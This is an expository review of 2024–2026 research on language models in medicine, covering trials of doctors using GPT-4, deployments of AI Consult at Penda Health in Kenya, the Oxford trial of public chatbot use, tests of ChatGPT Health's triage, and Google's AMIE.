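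Triage is plausibly harder to learn from text than diagnosis. A diagnosis usually has a correct answer that a biopsy or scan can confirm, and medical writing contains many such answers. The right level of care depends on how one weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit, and on what care is available nearby, which a short case rarely mentions. A model can also name the right disease and still misjudge how soon the patient must act, as Schmieding and colleagues had found with symptom checkers.

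Researchers compared the treatment advice of 31 language models on NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, according to the *Nature Medicine* tables. Depending on the model, up to 22.2% of cases led to recommendations that could have caused severe harm. The models' safety scores were only moderately related to their results on tests of medical knowledge.

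## Trials of language models with clinicians, 2024 to 2026

In most of the tests described so far, language models and doctors worked on the same cases separately. But many American health systems now give doctors a chatbot to use at work, often with little or no training. From late 2023, researchers ran randomised trials to see whether doctors do better with a model's help, and later studies tested the models in working clinics.

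### GPT-4 did better alone than with a doctor

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties, about half of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six unpublished written cases from Berner's 1994 study. Researchers later tested o1-preview on the same six cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical database UpToDate. The others had only the references.

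For each case the doctors named three possible diseases, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and suggested what to do next. The markers did not know which group a doctor belonged to. The final diagnosis was worth only two of the 19 points, while the findings for and against were worth 12.

Doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who had only references. The confidence interval for the two-point difference runs from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over the doctors who had only references was 16 points, but it made only three attempts at each of the six cases, and the confidence interval runs from two to 30 points.

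Every doctor whose transcript survived had used GPT-4, but they may have used it badly. The researchers had spent several rounds refining the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked without a doctor, whereas the doctors had no training, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never before the trial. Goh and colleagues therefore suggested training doctors to write better prompts, or building ready-made ones into hospital software. Doctors may also have held on to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The marking scheme could also have favoured GPT-4, which can fill in every box at length within seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes for a case may leave out a finding that seems too obvious to write down.

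### Changing the training and the order of work

Later trials changed the task, the training or the order in which doctors and models worked. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 practising doctors answered questions about treatment and tests for five written cases. According to a review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may explain some of the gain.

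*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which all the doctors had been trained in AI. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, doctors using GPT-4o scored 71% and those with conventional resources scored 43%. This is by far the largest gain in any of these trials, but it does not show that the training caused it, because both groups were trained. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored much lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement.

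In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh's six cases and marking scheme with 70 American doctors. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to assess the case independently, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and summarize where the two agreed and disagreed. A member of the research team also showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case. One group consulted GPT-4 from the start, while the other wrote down its own answers first and could revise them after consulting it.

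Both groups did better than doctors working with conventional references, and their total scores did not differ significantly. But doctors who consulted GPT-4 from the start scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The score for conventional references came from the second group's answers before it used GPT-4, so that group's improvement includes whatever doctors gain from looking at a case twice.

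GPT-4 was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but it did not do so reliably, and the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer had influenced it. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may partly be getting their own opinion back. Hiding the doctor's answer until the model has produced its list would be a simple remedy.

Two trials in 2026 tested more specialised help. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used difficult kidney cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reported on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and patients simulated by GPT-4o. In about half of them, a program listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses along with questions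 to ask. At least one of the researchers worked for the program's maker.

| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors without a model | Doctors with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 American doctors | Reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 American doctors, same cases | Reasoning | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% or 90% |
| 58 Pakistani doctors trained in AI | Reasoning | 43% | 71% | – |
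| Kidney cases | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Spanish simulated consultations | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | – |

Everett and colleagues give 90% for GPT-4 alone in their summary and 87% in their results. In the kidney and Spanish trials, doctors without the model could not look anything up, so the gains are larger than doctors should expect in practice. Wherever researchers also scored the model alone, it scored higher than the doctors using it, although in Everett's trial the difference could be due to chance. So on written cases, doctors were still discarding or overlooking some of what the models got right. That is a reason for doctors to defer to a model more often, provided they can tell when it is wrong.

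### Deliberately wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

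Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the researchers altered the advice on only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points on average.

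The trial had no group without GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether doctors with a model that is sometimes wrong do worse than doctors with none. Models also do not usually give wrong advice on half of all cases. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from wrong advice, even though they were free to ignore it.

Doctors and models can make the same mistake independently, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may not be showing automation bias. To account for this, the Spanish study also generated suggestions when the doctor could not see them. When the program's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of the consultations where it was hidden and 55.8% of those where it was visible. Only the 17-percentage-point difference could be due to the advice, and with so few consultations it could also be due to chance.

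In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether references help doctors catch errors. They used CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology first answered examination-style questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported them, and could change their own answers.

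With CORA's advice, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a ratio of nearly five to one, compared with two to one in the 1999 study of Iliad and QMR. How they treated the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| | Doctor judged that a source supported CORA's answer | Doctor judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
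| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Doctors made more correct changes of mind, and also more harmful ones, when the citations seemed to fit. The second row is based on only 48 decisions. It is also uncertain whether the citations caused the changes, since a doctor already persuaded by a wrong answer may be more likely to see support for it in the sources. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, which would have helped to identify the cause.

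A warning attached to doubtful advice may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. The researchers again planted errors in the advice on three of six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a red, yellow or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake, which is a less safe assumption for a model's own errors than for errors invented by researchers, because models learn from much the same text.

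### AI Consult in Kenya

All of these trials used written cases or simulated patients. The largest body of evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision.

In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records, which sent the current patient's notes to an OpenAI model and returned its advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months, far more than for any of the older programs. But officers pressed the button mainly when a case seemed difficult and skipped it for cases that looked familiar, so, as with the older programs, the mistakes of confident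 clinicians went unchecked. Obong’o and colleagues recommended software that gives advice without being asked.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that physicians reviewed 1,469 of the visits in which officers had asked for the most detailed type of advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of these visits. It contained invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4%, often because the model had misread an abbreviation. In one case the model took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

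In 115 visits, or 7.8%, the advice included something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable drug. Officers adopted that advice in whole or in part in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). They changed their notes in response to the advice in 38% of all 1,469 visits, so they seem to have taken up harmful suggestions more readily than suggestions in general. One reason may be that adding a drug is quicker than questioning the patient again. By comparison, the advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

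Penda rebuilt the tool for 2025. The new version ran automatically each time an officer finished a section of the record, such as the symptoms or the prescription. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant moderate concerns that the officer could open or ignore, and a red alert covered the screen until the officer acknowledged it. Early versions raised red alerts over missing details of the patient's history so often that Penda had to relax the threshold. Officers found it awkward to reverse a decision, so advice came too late if they had already explained the plan to the patient or the patient had left for the pharmacy.

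Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics after Penda randomly gave the new version of AI Consult to half of its officers. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

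Installing the software was not enough to produce this effect. In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers without it, whose alerts Penda could count because the model was running unseen in their records. The gap widened after Penda appointed an enthusiast in each clinic, coached the officers, and showed them how they ranked against colleagues in acting on red alerts. The share of visits in which officers with the tool triggered an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, so they may have learned from the tool as well as followed its advice, much as junior doctors in the 1980s learned from the Leeds forms.

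OpenAI paid for the study, recruited the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis. A bigger problem is that these physicians saw only the notes, and a tool that points out missing details will improve the notes even if the patient gets the same care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose officers did not. Chance could explain that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

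### The randomised trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how the same version affected patients' health. The team included several Penda staff. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported failure without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

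Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. The planned analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, gave 23% lower odds with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This difference was not statistically significant.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the trial randomised officers, not patients, and the officers in each group were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Clinics also differ in how ill their patients are and how easily patients can come back.

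| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 84 of 2,800 (3.0%) | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, yet the total is higher with the tool because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Similarly, a few officers whose patients often return can raise the raw total for their whole group. With 51 or 52 officers on each side, randomisation balances differences between officers less reliably than it would with thousands of patients.

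The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and is less certain than a raw count in a well-balanced trial. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it looks because the method pulls each clinic's result towards the average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and said it was not statistically significant, but gave no indication that the raw count of failures was higher with the tool than without it.

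The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions have that large an effect, and a tool whose advice officers can ignore was unlikely to. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Failures were also rare at Penda, while 18% of patients in the Swiss trial of Isabel met the main outcome, about nine times the share. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

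The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. The trial provides little evidence about rare harms because only 33 patients were admitted to hospital or died, too few to compare the groups. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Fourteen days is also too short to show benefits such as those from better control of blood pressure.

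The tool did improve the notes, as in the 2025 study. In a review of 2,000 visits, the physicians were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and supporting it.

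### Good advice that officers did not follow

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious warnings, and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. It considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% and was neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions to be clinically unjustified.

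Hospital doctors had overridden at least half of their drug alerts, but many of those alerts were unhelpful. At Penda most of the advice was sound, and officers still followed only part of it. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, and the effect of following it might be larger. Anything designers do to make officers more likely to follow a red alert would also make them more likely to follow the roughly 4% that are wrong.

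Unlike the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who followed bad advice on written cases, officers in Kenyan clinics passed over good advice while treating patients. The doctors had 75 minutes and could change an answer at no risk. An officer may see five or six patients an hour, as one of them, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR, and changing the plan can mean another examination or a test. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

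The panel's figure of 71.6% also calls for caution, because its members worked from the record, whereas the officers had seen the patient. An officer may have rejected a suggestion for a good reason that they didn't write down.

### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and less clinical training than doctors. The health worker questioned and examined each patient and drafted a plan, then received the model's comments and could revise it. A physician at the clinic next examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician compared the health worker's initial and final plans without being told which was which. Patients with relevant symptoms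 also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

The health workers liked the model. They changed the diagnosis for 41% of the 660 patients and the prescription for 54%, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them give better care. The physicians saw much less benefit. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that share by less than one percentage point. Diagnoses did not improve at all. Plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 points, from 38%, while the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose by about a quarter. (Ratings come from the last 491 patients, because a software fault had until then always shown the physicians the original plan first.)

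Laboratory results supported the physicians. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect more cases of any of the three conditions. The physicians were an imperfect standard, since they also failed to order a test for most of the patients with anaemia or a urinary infection.

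Doctors at a teaching hospital reviewed the notes of 59 of the same patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the physicians thought the original plan harmful or the revision a marked change. They judged that the model's help had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met these patients saw a fall of only about four points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The hospital doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that these patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment. Because the doctors who reviewed only notes saw a larger benefit than the physicians who had met the patients, the error reductions in the 2025 Penda study may overstate what patients gained.

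The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues concluded that the health workers were not filtering out the poorer advice, a job that makers of such tools usually leave to the clinician.

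The researchers also reran the model using the symptoms the physician had recorded instead of those the health worker had recorded. Its advice improved, so better questioning of the patient would have helped, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

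## Chatbots that talk to patients, 2024 to 2026

In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, a health worker questioned the patient before the language model received any information, and then decided what to do with its advice. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms choose what to mention and act on the answer without anyone else checking it.

### Public use and ChatGPT's health service

In March 2026, 32% of American adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another KFF survey, 29% said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, a Newsweek article (Tanatarova 2026), reports both figures. They are close, so most people who try a chatbot for this purpose may well keep using it, though the surveys asked different questions. In October the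 Pew Research Center found that 78% of Americans were open to AI translating information for patients, while 51% worried about the privacy of their data.

OpenAI's count is far larger because it covers the whole world. In July 2026 the company reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT health-related questions. The symptom checker iTriage claimed 50 million a year in 2015, but OpenAI also counts people who want a test result explained or a better exercise routine.

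OpenAI first offered a separate health section of ChatGPT to a limited group in January 2026. More than 70% of those users' health conversations took place outside it, such as while planning meals or looking for recipes. So when the company opened the service to all American adults with an account on July 23, it let ChatGPT use their health data in any conversation. Users can connect Apple Health, which collects data from phones and watches, and medical records from many American hospitals. ChatGPT asks permission before using this data, unless the user has turned that request off. It can compare a new blood test with earlier ones, or summarise what has changed since the last appointment.

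OpenAI does not use the connected data to train its main models or target advertising. But HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, does not cover consumer health apps (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*, January 2026).

Unlike a symptom checker, the service has no fixed questions or set list of triage levels. It also has access to the user's records, while older software for the public knew only what the user typed. The records can supply the name of a drug the user has forgotten. However, OpenAI warns that they may still list a drug the patient has stopped taking. ChatGPT also still depends on the user to describe new symptoms, such as a pain that began an hour ago.

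### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people assess symptoms with help from a language model. The Oxford team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms at home, work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing their GP. The team randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

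The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Working alone, the models identified the diseases in almost all of these cases, but accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when members of the public used them. Accuracy in choosing a course of action fell much less, partly because the models alone chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time. Earlier tests also found that the models triage less well than they diagnose.

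### Where the information went

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models' replies were sometimes misleading or incorrect. The models also tended to mix good suggestions with poor ones, and participants had trouble telling them apart.

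Small losses at each stage can add up to a large one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model gets the necessary facts in 70% of conversations and names the right condition in 70% of those, and that the user then picks it out from the other suggestions 70% of the time. Only 34% of users would end up with the right condition.

The wording of a message could greatly change the answer, for example whether a participant wrote that a headache had come on "suddenly". The model was right to respond to that word, because a severe headache that starts within seconds can mean bleeding around the brain, while one that builds up over an afternoon is usually harmless. But someone without medical training doesn't know that the word matters. The invented woman with pressure in her chest had the same difficulty with the decision tree, but she was answering a badly worded question, whereas a chatbot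 user may leave out the crucial detail without having been asked about it.

A good clinician would ask how the headache began. A chatbot can also ask, but whether it does depends on its training. Many users of the three models got an answer based on their first message.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They tried multiple-choice medical questions, on which the models did well, and conversations in which another language model played the patient. Neither predicted how the models would do with human users. This weakens much of the evidence in the previous two sections, including Microsoft's test, in which software with the full case file answered every question clearly.

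The Oxford results may not apply to current models. All three models tested came out in 2024, and OpenAI has since trained its models to ask for missing details and to recognise when someone needs urgent care. It reports large gains on both with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users had in July 2026. Judging by the trial's transcripts, these are the right abilities to improve. But OpenAI measured the gains on scenarios and marking schemes written by doctors, and similar tests failed to predict the Oxford results. Even when a stronger model asks for a detail, the user may not give it. To show that the problem has gone, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models and human users.

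The other reply is that participants were only pretending to be ill. Real patients might do better, because they know how their symptoms feel and have a strong reason to answer questions carefully. They might also do worse, because the participants were given the important facts in writing, while a patient has to pick them out of everything they feel. The pretence affected the control group equally, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the percentages.

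### A test of ChatGPT Health's triage

Two days after OpenAI launched the first version of its health service, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test results and vital signs as well. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex and sometimes adding an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the judgement. They sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation.

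ChatGPT had to reply with a short explanation, a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), and a percentage for its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors set the right answers using published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The results below come from the other half, where only one letter was right.

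| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It made the news because it seems to mean that ChatGPT Health under-triages half of all emergencies. Of the 33 under-triaged answers, 28 concerned asthma. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the test results in one version suggested that the lungs were beginning to fail. ChatGPT usually identified the warning signs, but it cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences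 and advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

According to the published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer for the journal objected to the small number of emergencies. The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. Across both sets, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 emergency answers, or 17%. This combined rate is no more reliable as an estimate of the true rate than the rate from the first set, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose.

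The perfect score on the aorta calls for some caution because the vignette described sudden, severe, tearing pain that spread to the back. Richard never described his pain that way, even when the telephone handler asked. The Mount Sinai researchers think ChatGPT recognises classic descriptions but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The asthma result fits this explanation, but two conditions are too few to establish it.

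Test results had mixed effects, which matters for a service that encourages people to connect their records. They helped most with harmless complaints. When people could safely stay at home, ChatGPT told them to see a doctor in 61 of 64 answers without test results and in 22 of 64 with them. But in the diabetic emergency, it under-triaged the patient in five of 16 answers when it had the blood results and in none when it had only the symptoms. The results met the definition of the condition, but ChatGPT treated the ones that were still normal as reassuring.

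The team also checked when ChatGPT displayed its message directing people to a suicide crisis line. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a suicide method, the message appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 conversations, and it did not appear consistently for the patients at highest risk.

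### Objections to the question format

The journal's reviewers also doubted that the messages resembled what the public would write, and one wanted ChatGPT to answer in its own words. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar complaint, saying that people use the service by asking follow-up questions and adding context, according to the health care research firm Advisory Board (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues replied to the reviewers that single-letter answers can be scored without interpretation. They also argued that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so errors with real users would probably be at least as common.

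Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The team included Enrico Coiera, who had criticised Babylon's study in 2018. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and changed the format one step at a time. The results for the four vignettes behind the 51.6% figure were as follows.

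| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8% |

So the measured rate can triple without any change in the patient's illness. This supports the complaint that the figure depends on the format. But the format closest to ordinary use did worst in this test, which contradicts the idea that ordinary conversation would solve the problem. An earlier version of the paper had argued for that idea from a smaller experiment, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

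The free-text answers were also better than their score suggests. Two language models had sorted each one into the four levels, and every answer they counted as under-triage fell into level C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get help the same day. For the diabetic without test results, the tested models typically recognised the likely cause and told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up) at once, and to go to the emergency room if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The four levels don't include conditional advice like this. The doctor who audited a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency room.

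The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in an emergency. The strongest finding is the over-triage of people who could have stayed at home. It did not come from one disputed case, although it also rests on only four scenarios. Older symptom checkers over-triaged such people too.

A chatbot that gives conditional advice is not necessarily safe, however. "Go to the emergency room if your blood sugar is high" works only if the patient measures it, understands the result and goes. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not have, and more than a third asked the patient a question. Neither study let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a test with several turns and prewritten patient answers. That would show whether the model asks the right questions and uses the answers, but a script would always supply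 the right facts, which the Oxford participants often failed to do.

John Mafi, a primary care doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Advisory Board that software of this kind needs a controlled trial to check that its benefits outweigh its harms. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for research on diagnosis in San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test will be real-world triage, where he thinks clinicians still do better than the software.

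### How AMIE learned to take a history

Google designed AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to lead the conversation, as a doctor does when taking a history (the questioning before any physical examination), whereas ChatGPT users normally lead it themselves. Its developers used medical exam questions and written cases to teach it to list diagnoses, and also trained it on transcripts of about 89,000 conversations between American doctors and their patients. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* that these were not enough, because real conversations are full of interruptions, slang and half-finished sentences, and seldom involve rare diseases.

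The researchers therefore had AMIE practise on itself. Given the name of a disease, it read web pages about it and invented a patient. Copies of AMIE then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator. Another copy, which was given the right diagnosis, commented on the doctor's questions, manner and conclusions, and the doctor repeated the consultation using these comments. The researchers trained the next version of AMIE on the improved conversations, then repeated the process. Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. Because every patient had a known disease, software could discard the conversations that ended in the wrong diagnosis.

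Before each reply to a patient, AMIE reviews what it has learned so far, drafts a response and revises it. The patient sees only the final version.

The main test of AMIE resembled a practical examination for medical students. Actors in Canada and India played the patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor had one text conversation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialists compared the diagnoses and the conversations. AMIE was more likely than the doctors to have the right disease on its list, whether the specialists counted only the first entry or the first ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including empathy.

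To find out why AMIE did better, the researchers then gave it the transcripts of the doctors' conversations. Its lists of possible diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own conversations. So the doctors had collected enough information, and AMIE had drawn better conclusions from it. This matches the tests on written cases, where language models did well with facts that other people had gathered. It also means that AMIE's questions were about as good as a doctor's, at least with an actor who knew the case.

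The format put the doctors at a disadvantage because they usually see patients or talk to them by telephone or video, and in a typed conversation they could not use tone of voice or appearance. AMIE's replies were also longer, which may have made them seem more caring. Only ten of the scenarios were mainly about patients with no new disease of concern, although ruling out disease is much of a primary care doctor's work. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a later study in which AMIE and doctors followed the same patients, again played by actors, over three visits.

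### Real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Many of the researchers worked for Google, whose parent company paid for the study. This version of AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, with no extra medical training. Detailed instructions took it through five stages: learning the main complaint, asking about it, checking its provisional diagnoses, presenting them and answering questions. Before presenting its diagnoses, it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it, a sensible precaution against the kind of loss seen in the Oxford trial.

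Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by typing on a computer up to five days beforehand. A supervising doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if there was a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, serious distress caused by the conversation, potential clinical harm, or a request to stop. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, and the doctor who would see them received both the list and the transcript.

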